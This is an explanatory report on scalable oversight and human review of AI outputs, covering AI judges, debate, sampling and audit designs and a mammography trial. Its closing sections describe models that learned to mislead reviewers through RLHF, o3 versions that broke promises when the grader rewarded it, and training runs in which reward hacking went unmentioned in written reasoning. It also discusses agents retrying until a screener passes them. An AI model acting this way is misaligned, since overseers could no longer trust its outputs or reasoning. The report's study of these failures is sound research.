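These were small models. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Llama, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini on more than 31,000 CVEs. ChatGPT-5 was the most precise, and results varied by CVSS metric. NIST and the bodies that issue CVEs often disagree about the right answer, so better models will not raise such figures to 100%. In the Inspector General's small test, an AI model was about as inconsistent as the human specialists.

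Models' scores also depend on what the reporter chooses to include. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) compares how models score bug bounty reports with the answers agreed during triage. One report didn't say who calls the faulty function, so it was unclear where an attacker could strike from, and some models gave the opposite answer to the official one. In the study's examples, reading a single metric differently moved the score by up to 1.4 points. Human scorers also struggle with thin descriptions, but a model that reads only the report has no other source for checking whether a bounty hunter exaggerated.

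Showing the model the code avoids some of this. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026) had models predict scores from pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code. They found that a fairly small model running on a company's own computers could come close to the best cloud service. This matters because companies may not want to send flaws that are still secret to an outside provider.

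Even an excellent severity scorer would not solve the NVD's problem, because the analysts would still have to write the product lists.

### Helping a weaker judge

A judge who can't assess a long piece of work may still be able to assess a specific complaint about it. For example, it is much easier to check whether line 212 divides by zero when the list is empty than to check whether an entire 300-line change is correct.

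McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by training a model to critique AI-written code. On naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it did so less than the model alone. Judges lose time to invented bugs, much as maintainers do to false vulnerability reports.

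In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Suppose one model argues that a code change is safe because a function never receives an empty list, and the other points to a line elsewhere that passes the function an empty list. The judge only has to read that line. The hope is that a false argument has a weak point, and that an equally able opponent will find it and show it to the judge.

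Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges (people or models) were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the judges were people, many of their mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer so often, so these results do not show that debate is better than a judge working alone.

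Research from 2026 makes the harder comparison, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with judging from the answer alone, and reports that debate helps a weaker judge grade a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, in a design meant to ensure that the judges didn't already know the answers. People became more accurate after a debate. Weaker AI models mostly did not gain as much. Some improved significantly, and others got worse.

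The two studies set different tasks, so both may be right. The second covered only ten discoveries, so a few unusual questions could have affected its result. If that result holds up, debate will be less useful for reducing a backlog, because the judges who benefit most are the people whose time is scarce. Debate raises *d*, the share of bad items the judge recognizes, but reading the arguments takes time, which may lower *f*, the share of items the judge gets to.

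*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method meant to make the judge's task easier. The models work together to reduce their disagreement to its crux, a simpler point that the judge can verify, rather than competing to persuade. The method did better than debate, especially when the judge was much weaker than the models. The crux may sometimes be something a program can test, such as whether a function can receive an empty list.

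The human judge can still get the simple check wrong, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses two separate error rates. The first is how often a check passes a false claim even when the judge performs it properly, and the second is how often the judge performs it badly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, up to 15% of false claims could survive one round. Better models might lower the first rate, but reviewers would still make more mistakes when tired.

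All these methods work less well as the gap between the judge and the system being judged widens. Engels and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. From how models performed in four games, they estimated how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side would normally win about 91% of games. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. Success fell for every method as the overseen system became stronger, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes in its summary of the work.

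These are estimates from games, and a 400-point gap is large. A developer who uses one model to check another that is only slightly stronger should do better.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose two AI judges each miss 10% of bad outputs, and people look at anything that either judge flags. If the judges' mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad outputs. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss the same 10%, and the second judge catches no additional bad outputs.

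Real judges fall between these extremes. If φ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Correlation between mistakes | Bad outputs that both judges miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values come from experiments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine. A standard formula converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the size of the panel:

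equivalent number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the nine to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item.

A developer who tracks only how often judges agree will not see this problem. Two independent judges with a 10% miss rate disagree about 18% of bad outputs, which at least alerts people to check them. Two identical judges with the same miss rate never disagree, so they look more reliable, but together they miss 10% of bad outputs, ten times as many as the independent pair.

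Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after accounting for the higher agreement expected between accurate models. Harder questions didn't explain much of the trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent it. People are likely to rely on AI judges most when a model's mistakes are too subtle for people to notice, and by then the judges may be prone to the same mistakes.

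Similar mistakes also bias the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models judge whether other models' answers were correct. When a judge and the model it graded had chosen the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as right. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models. Underrating is a problem for scalable oversight, where the model under review is often better than the judge, because training on such grades could teach it to repeat the judge's mistakes.

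Using a different kind of judge is not always enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized "decision models" from two vendors and finds that they tend to be wrong in the same places. It also partly answers the objection, since some apparent mistakes may come from unstated rules or from disagreement among human raters. If the official answer to a question is wrong, nine good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. The study could not separate these causes, so the measured correlations may overstate the problem by an unknown amount.

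Another reply is that independence matters less when judges are more accurate. Two judges that each miss the same 1% of flawed outputs do as well together as two independent judges that each miss 10%. This is a good argument for using the most capable judge available. It is less reassuring if the outputs that every judge misses include the most harmful ones, which an average miss rate would not reveal.

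A program can catch some of a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answer. If the judge accepts both a claim and its opposite, at least one verdict is wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check fails when models share a mistake and stick to it consistently, because there is then no contradiction to find. Debate has a similar weakness, since neither debater will point out an error that both believe.

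Running the code is more likely to expose such a mistake, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on a model's judgment. This advantage shrinks if the same model also wrote the test, since the test may repeat the mistake. For questions that running code can't settle, Hossain et al. and Kim et al. both recommend checking AI judges against a set of trusted answers.

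## Which triage designs keep oversight reliable when people can check only a small share?

Trusted answers have to come from people, who can supply only a few of them. A developer therefore needs a rule for deciding which outputs people see. Four tests separate good rules from bad ones:

- Harm caught: how many harmful outputs do reviewers find?
- Known error rate: can the team estimate how much harm remains in the outputs nobody checked?
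- No permanent blind spot: does every kind of output have some chance of review?
- Resistance to gaming: would the rule still work if whoever produces the outputs, a person or an AI model, adapted to it?

A hypothetical example shows how much the designs differ. An AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its developer can have people review 400 of them. The example assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful output they read, although people often miss rare problems.

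If reviewers pick outputs at random, they find an average of 0.4 harmful ones a day. They find none on about two days out of three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%).

If an automatic screener first flags 10,000 outputs, including 800 of the harmful ones, then 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and reviewing 400 of them finds 32 harmful outputs. That is 80 times as many as random selection would find, but 968 harmful outputs still get through. Of these, 768 were flagged but nobody had time to read them, and the screener missed the other 200.

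### What a risk ranking leaves out

Teams that can't read everything the screener flags usually start with the outputs that look riskiest. This works badly for mistakes that look safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests ways of choosing which of a language model's answers to financial questions people should review. When people could review 20% of the answers, rankings based on the model's outputs caught only 7% to 25% of its confident errors, while random selection would have caught about 20%. Probes of the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%.

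A ranking can also exclude a whole category of error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should see the answers where their time will do the most good, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. Their score for each answer is:

review value = chance that it is wrong × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by review value.

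Despite the improvement, reviewers would have seen none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, in the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error. These answers got a low score for ease of correction because the evidence may not point to one right wording. The total severity of the errors left unreviewed also went up. The researchers set the scores for ease and impact themselves, and other choices would change which errors are left out, but any fixed ranking under a tight budget can leave a whole type of error unreviewed. The same problem is called starvation when low-priority jobs are never reached in an overloaded queue.

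### A random audit of what nobody flagged

The usual remedy is to reserve some reviews for a random sample of the outputs the screener did not flag. If the developer in the invented case reserves 100 of its 400 daily reviews for this audit, reviewers find 24 harmful outputs a day with the other 300, instead of 32 with all 400. On most days, they find none in the random sample.

Even if 100 random checks of unflagged outputs all come back clean, many harmful outputs may remain. If a share *x* of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the probability that all 100 checks come back clean is (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 3%. At 95% confidence, 100 clean checks therefore show only that less than about 3% of unflagged outputs are harmful. With 990,000 unflagged outputs a day, nearly 30,000 could be harmful, when the true number is 200.

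The audit becomes more informative as results accumulate. After a year, reviewers would have checked 36,500 unflagged outputs and found about seven harmful ones. They could then estimate that the screener misses between about 75 and 390 harmful outputs a day. This assumes that neither the AI system nor the screener changes in that time, which is unlikely at a company that releases several models a year.

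The audit's more immediate use is as an alarm. If an update broke the screener and misses rose from 200 to 20,000 a day, 100 random checks would have an 87% chance of finding at least one on the first day. A team that read only flagged outputs might not notice the failure, and its queue might even get shorter.

Misses can be a larger problem than false positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that an AI model had assigned to LinkedIn records. The first 350 checks found 62 misses and eight false positives, and the estimated ratio was 22 misses for every false positive. An audit confined to records with the label would have found only the false positives. The researchers' diagnostic, applied to the first round, indicated that the second round should be spent on records without the label.

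Instead of dividing reviews into two fixed groups, a team can give every item a chance of selection that rises with its risk. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, which has used it daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In the version Pinterest uses, an item's weight is:

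weight = number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant keeps the weight above zero even when the risk score is close to zero, so every item in the pool has some chance of selection. Pinterest then counts each sampled item in inverse proportion to that chance to get an unbiased estimate.

The same correction works in the invented case. A flagged output has a 3% chance of review, so each harmful one that reviewers find counts as about 33. An unflagged output has a one in 9,900 chance, so each harmful one found counts as 9,900. The estimates are right on average but very unstable, because reviewers find a harmful unflagged output only about once in 50 days, and on that day the estimate jumps by 9,900. Pinterest avoids some of this by having an AI model label the sample, which allows a much larger sample.

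Auditors can also use earlier results to choose which cases to check next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method of searching for a group of cases on which a system does badly. After each round, auditors train a model on the results so far, use it to predict where the system performs worst, and sample more there. If no bad group is apparent, they explore cases whose results could plausibly be poor. This search would normally make the statistical results unreliable, because people who keep looking until they find a problem will eventually find one by chance. The method avoids this by using tests that stay valid however often the auditors look.

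Bodkin and colleagues propose such a mixture for companies that automate AI research. Auditors would have a fixed budget and wide discretion over what to examine, guided partly by metrics that suggest which work people have not reviewed. A portion of the audits would be random, or spread across the company's units by stratified sampling, so that results from different periods are comparable. Discretion helps auditors find problems, but only the random portion can show whether those problems are becoming more common.

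Random audits are also hard to game if the sample is drawn after the outputs are finished, because an AI model then can't predict which ones will be reviewed and behave well only on those. But when only one in every 9,900 unflagged outputs is reviewed, a producer who breaks the rules occasionally will probably go undetected for a long time.

### Letting the system decide when to ask

Another design, learning to defer, trains a system to either handle a case itself or pass it to a person, depending on who is more likely to be right. Early versions ignored how much work people could take on, so if one expert was better than everyone else, the best policy in theory was to send that expert every case.

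*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added limits on each person's workload. One model estimates the chance that the automatic decision is right, and another estimates the same for each expert. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without giving anyone more cases than they can handle. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine analysts, this cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The analysts were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about people who get tired or come to rely on the software.

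A growing queue changes which cases are worth deferring. In Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a system knows how confident a language model is in each answer and has to learn how often answers at that level of confidence are right. The best policy is to defer an answer when:

cost of a wrong answer × (1 − accuracy) > cost of one more review

The system should send an answer for another review when the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer, exceeds the cost of the review. The cost of the review includes the delay it causes for later cases. If a wrong answer costs $100 and another review costs $10, the system should send answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the cost of a review to $40, it should send only those less than 60% likely to be right.

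So the standard for accepting an unchecked answer drops when reviewers are busy, and in this model the system accepts everything once the queue is full. That is sensible if the team can quantify the harm from every mistake and has estimated it well. It is dangerous when a mistake could cause severe harm, because the answers that most need review may arrive in the busiest week.

The system also learns only from cases that people review, so it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level are right 80% of the time, and the first five that experts review are all correct, which has a 33% chance. A naive system then estimates 100% accuracy at that level, stops sending such answers to experts, and gets no data that would correct the estimate. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social platforms,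 where people review only the posts that an algorithm selects.

Saketos and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm that treats every confidence level as unreliable at first and assumes the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far. Five correct answers are therefore not enough for it to stop the reviews. In theory, the extra loss from having to learn grows slowly over time, and the algorithm performed well in tests on mathematical and medical questions.

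But their analysis assumes that the model's accuracy at each level never changes and that the experts are always right. Once the algorithm has enough evidence that a level is safe, it can permanently stop requesting reviews at that level. If the developer then installs a new model, the old evidence no longer applies, and the algorithm gets no new labels there to correct it. Learning to defer therefore still needs a small random audit, and it needs to restart whenever the model changes.

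### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

Sometimes a developer mainly needs to know how often a system fails, for instance to decide whether to release it. An AI judge can grade every output, but its average will be wrong if it is too harsh or too lenient. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how a small human sample can correct that average. Count a bad output as 1 and a good one as 0. Then:

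estimated failure rate = judge's average over all outputs − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) over the sample

The second term measures how far off the judge's average is. The method requires no assumptions about how good the judge is, but people must check a representative sample, such as a random one.

Suppose a judge grades 100,000 answers and calls 9% of them bad. People check a random 400. In that sample, the judge called four good answers bad and missed eight bad ones, so its average was too low by 4/400, or one percentage point. The corrected estimate is 10%. With *n* answers checked by people and *N* graded by the judge alone, the 95% margin of error is:

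1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ *n* + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ *N*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the first variance for a yes-or-no judge as the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the average error. Here that is 0.03 − 0.01², or 0.0299, which gives a margin of error of 1.7 points. Without the judge, the 400 human verdicts would have given a margin of 2.9 points, and reaching 1.7 would have taken about 1,200 human reviews.

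Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this reasoning to plan how many human ratings are needed. The number depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the LLM judge's ratings predict. If *R*² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 would be without a judge. Having the judge rate more items soon stops helping, because matching those 200 ratings always takes at least 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that the judge reduces the required sample by a proportion of about *R*².

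People should rate more items where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, *R*² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first half and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Equal sampling would need about 101, so the reduction is modest.

These examples assume a good judge, which scalable oversight may lack. Dorner proves in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In the example with 100,000 answers, the judge was more accurate than the model, with an error rate of 3% compared with 10%. Kim's reduction from 200 to 65 would also be impossible if the judge were no better than the model.

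The basic method can even make the estimate less precise when failures are rare. In the invented case, the screener wrongly flags 9,200 outputs a day and misses 200, and the true number of failures is 1,000. If people check 400 outputs at random and use them to correct the screener's count, the margin of error is roughly 9,500 outputs a day. Using only the human verdicts gives a margin of about 3,100. Neither estimate is useful, but the screener's false alarms make the margin about three times as wide.

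*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the judge adds nothing. With large samples, this prevents the judge from making the estimate worse. With very few human labels, the weight itself is uncertain, and the accompanying software does not report results from fewer than 15 labels. A sample of 15 is far too small to learn anything about a failure that happens once in 1,000 outputs.

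Pinterest's experience confirms that false alarms matter most for rare problems. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the AI labeler wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of everything it flags is acceptable. Missing 10% of the violations would distort the estimate far less. If the team knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false positive rate)

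Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies this formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It also treats sudden increases as suspect until experts have looked at the items that contributed most.

A corrected average helps people make decisions about the system as a whole, such as whether to delay a release. Even a precise average doesn't stop any particular harmful output.

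### Reading some cases once and others twice

Reviews can also vary in depth. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is a rare large test of this approach with real consequences. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening program. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard procedure or to one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

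*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how examinations were assigned to one or two radiologists. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The riskiest 1% had an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the alarm was obviously false. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after reading the images without the marks.

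If nine in ten examinations need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. In the interim results, from about 80,000 women, examinations with AI support needed 44% fewer readings than those without it (46,345 versus 83,231).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

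| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The third row makes this trial especially useful. A cancer that radiologists miss often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. The researchers followed participants for two years and counted these later diagnoses, called interval cancers. This let them estimate the misses without relying on the AI system or the radiologists who had read the images. Without the follow-up, they would have known that AI support found more cancers but not how many it missed.

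The interval cancers are also a reason for some caution about the increase from 73.8% to 80.5%. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have mattered) or deaths from breast cancer.

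The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces misses. Misses are unlikely to have risen by more than 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance, even with 44% less reading. False alarms were equally common in both groups.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the routing, because the same AI system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the trial supports replacing some second readings, whereas more than 99.9% of the developer's outputs in the invented case get no human reading.

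Varying the depth of review can help there too. Suppose a quick look takes a tenth as long as a full review, and reviewers spend half their time on quick looks at 2,000 flagged outputs, about 160 of them harmful. If quick looks pass on 70% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the others, about 112 harmful and 92 harmless outputs would get full reviews, which would take the other half of the reviewers' time. They would find 112 harmful outputs, compared with 32 if they did only full reviews. The gain depends on quick looks being fairly accurate, so a team should test them on known harmful outputs before relying on them.

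When an AI output causes an incident, developers can record whether the screener had flagged it and how closely anyone had read it. Over time, these records would show how often harm came from the outputs that got the least attention, although they would leave out harm that nobody noticed.

### Producing no more than people can check

Every design so far treats the 1,000,000 outputs as fixed. If reviewers have to read everything the screener flags, and it flags 1% of outputs, 400 reviews are enough for 40,000 outputs a day. Those 40,000 would include 40 harmful outputs. Reviewers would catch 32 of them, the same number as before, but eight would get through instead of 968.

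This would block 96% of production. A developer might accept that for an agent that changes a power grid's software, but would be unlikely to for a chatbot. A less restrictive rule, often called gating, holds back only flagged outputs unless someone has approved them. In the invented case, gating would stop all 800 flagged harmful outputs and release the 368 flagged harmless ones that reviewers had time to approve. The other 8,832 flagged harmless outputs would never go out, but they are less than 1% of production. The default for unread items can thus matter much more than which items reviewers read.

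Gating creates an incentive to get around the screener. If an agent whose work is held back keeps trying until something passes, it will eventually find harmful versions that the screener misses. Developers should limit and count retries, and reviewers should check some of the outputs that passed only after several attempts. Managers may also be tempted to make the screener less strict when too much work is waiting, which would improve every measure except harm.

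Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will pace its reports to what maintainers can absorb. The company won't send large numbers of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a rate. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from these limits, so urgent reports don't wait behind routine ones.

Pacing reports protects maintainers, but the unreported flaws still wait at Anthropic, which already has a large backlog of unexamined candidates. The policy also shortens the previous 90-day deadline for publishing details. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaws are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, unless a patch comes first. This makes pacing more important, because a maintainer who receives too many reports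 at once has a third of the time to deal with the serious ones.

A producer can also screen its own results before asking anyone to read them. This is most useful when good results are rare, as with attempted proofs of hard theorems. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) aim to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones. If 1% of solutions are valid, experts without a screener read about 100 for each valid one they find. A screener that rejects 60% of invalid solutions and 5% of valid ones reduces that to about 43.

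Their method has one model search for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. A second model checks whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method reduced the number of invalid solutions that people had to read by 46% compared with having a model vote repeatedly on the whole solution, and by 57% after the researchers trained the second model. They measured this on problems with known answers, which they also used to decide how strict the screening should be. On new problems, a team would need a sample of solutions known to be valid to check that the screening was not rejecting good ones.

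### Using other people's checks

A team that can't do enough reviews itself can accept reviews from others. If every result is labeled with the reviewer's name, the team can accept the work immediately and withdraw it later if the reviewer proves unreliable. NIST's internal system long did not allow such labeling for CISA's data. Anthropic's policy follows this principle by labeling reports that began with an AI system and marking the source of each suggested patch.

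A label doesn't show whether a check was done well, so the team has to repeat some of the checks. Suppose the developer in the invented case hires a firm to review another 1,000 flagged outputs a day. About 80 of them are harmful, and the firm recognizes 90% of those, or 72. It clears the other 928 outputs, including eight harmful ones. If the developer's own reviewers recheck 40 of the cleared outputs a day, they will find about ten of the firm's mistakes in a month, which is enough to tell a good firm from a careless one. In their other 360 reviews each day, they find 29 harmful outputs, which brings the daily total for both groups to about 101.

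Rechecking flagged outputs reveals mistakes faster than rechecking unflagged ones, because harmful outputs are much more common among those flagged. It also makes sense to recheck mainly the outputs the firm cleared, since a wrongly cleared output is released, while a false alarm is usually reviewed again.

The developer's reviewers should not see the firm's verdict before reaching their own. The developer should also choose which outputs the firm reviews and which to recheck. A firm that chooses its own cases can pick the easy ones, and one that knows which cases will be rechecked can save its effort for those.

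The table shows how each design does on the four tests and how many catches per day it makes in the invented case. In practice, a team would combine several designs.

| Design | Harmful outputs reviewers catch | Error rate for unchecked outputs | Permanent blind spots | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 0.4 | Measurable if failures are common | None, but rare problems take a long time to appear | High if the draw comes after the output |
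| Risk ranking only | 32 | Unknown | Anything that looks safe | Low once producers learn the rule |
| Risk ranking with 100 random audits | 24 | Large failures show within days; a rough rate takes about a year | None, though coverage is thin | Moderate |
| Learning to defer | About 32, if its confidence signal is as good as the screener | Known only for levels that people still review | Levels the system has judged safe | Low if a model can appear confident |
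| AI judge corrected by a random human sample | 0.4 | Good for common failures, poor for rare ones | None in the sample | High if producers can't predict the sample |
| Varied depth | About 112, if quick looks work well | Measurable with follow-up or an audit | None if everything gets at least a quick look, which is impossible here | Moderate |
| Pacing to 40,000 outputs a day | 32 of the 40 produced | Unknown without an audit | Whatever the screener never flags | Moderate; managers may loosen the screener |
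| Outside checks with rechecks | About 101 | Measurable for the firm's work, unknown for unflagged outputs | Whatever the screener never flags | Moderate if the developer chooses the cases |

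## Where does the comparison with AI oversight break down?

Much of the evidence behind these designs comes from software flaws and medical images, which do not change in response to the people who check them. AI outputs differ from CVE records in four ways that could matter. The system that produces the outputs can learn from its reviewers, many outputs are never put to a real test, the developer decides how many to produce, and few outsiders see them.

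### A model learns from its reviewers

Reviewing a software flaw doesn't change the flaw, but a language model's outputs change when developers train it on reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, the training rewards the model for making it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to build a deceptive model. The researchers trained two small open models with reinforcement learning, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. One model answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, the benchmark Bowman and colleagues had used, and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.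 The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
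|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on ratings for the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed. Those programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easier to find.

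The programming result partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train on, so they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which is roughly how a hurried student would check a program. These tests matched people's verdicts almost as well as a second person's verdicts did. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from training on simple checks, and better checks would have prevented much of it.

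In these experiments, *d*, the share of bad items that reviewers recognize, fell from about 70% to 52% for programs. A fall like this can make an audit misleading. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are wrong both before and after training, and reviewers never reject a correct one. They would find errors in 28% of the programs before training and 21% after. Because reviewers missed more errors after training, the developer would wrongly conclude that the error rate had fallen by a quarter.

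These were small models that are now several years old. Newer work tests whether a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

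The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. For a late version, the copy whose documents favored finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9%. The model became honest when it had reason to expect honesty to score well, and further training might undo that just as easily.

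These versions had no safety training, so they probably behave worse than the models OpenAI releases. But the experiment shows why good behavior under review is limited evidence. A model that does what its developers intend looks identical to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Developers can also accidentally make a model harder to review. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and reviewers read it for signs of reward hacking, or getting a high grade through a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-production training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking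 became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of openly mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model was cheating more. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

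Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's own report that it had exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Mythos Preview and two other models, and went unnoticed for a long time. This exposure doesn't prove that the reasoning became less honest, because some rewards do more damage than others. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a coin-flip exercise in which a length penalty led a model to use abbreviations that people could no longer interpret with certainty.

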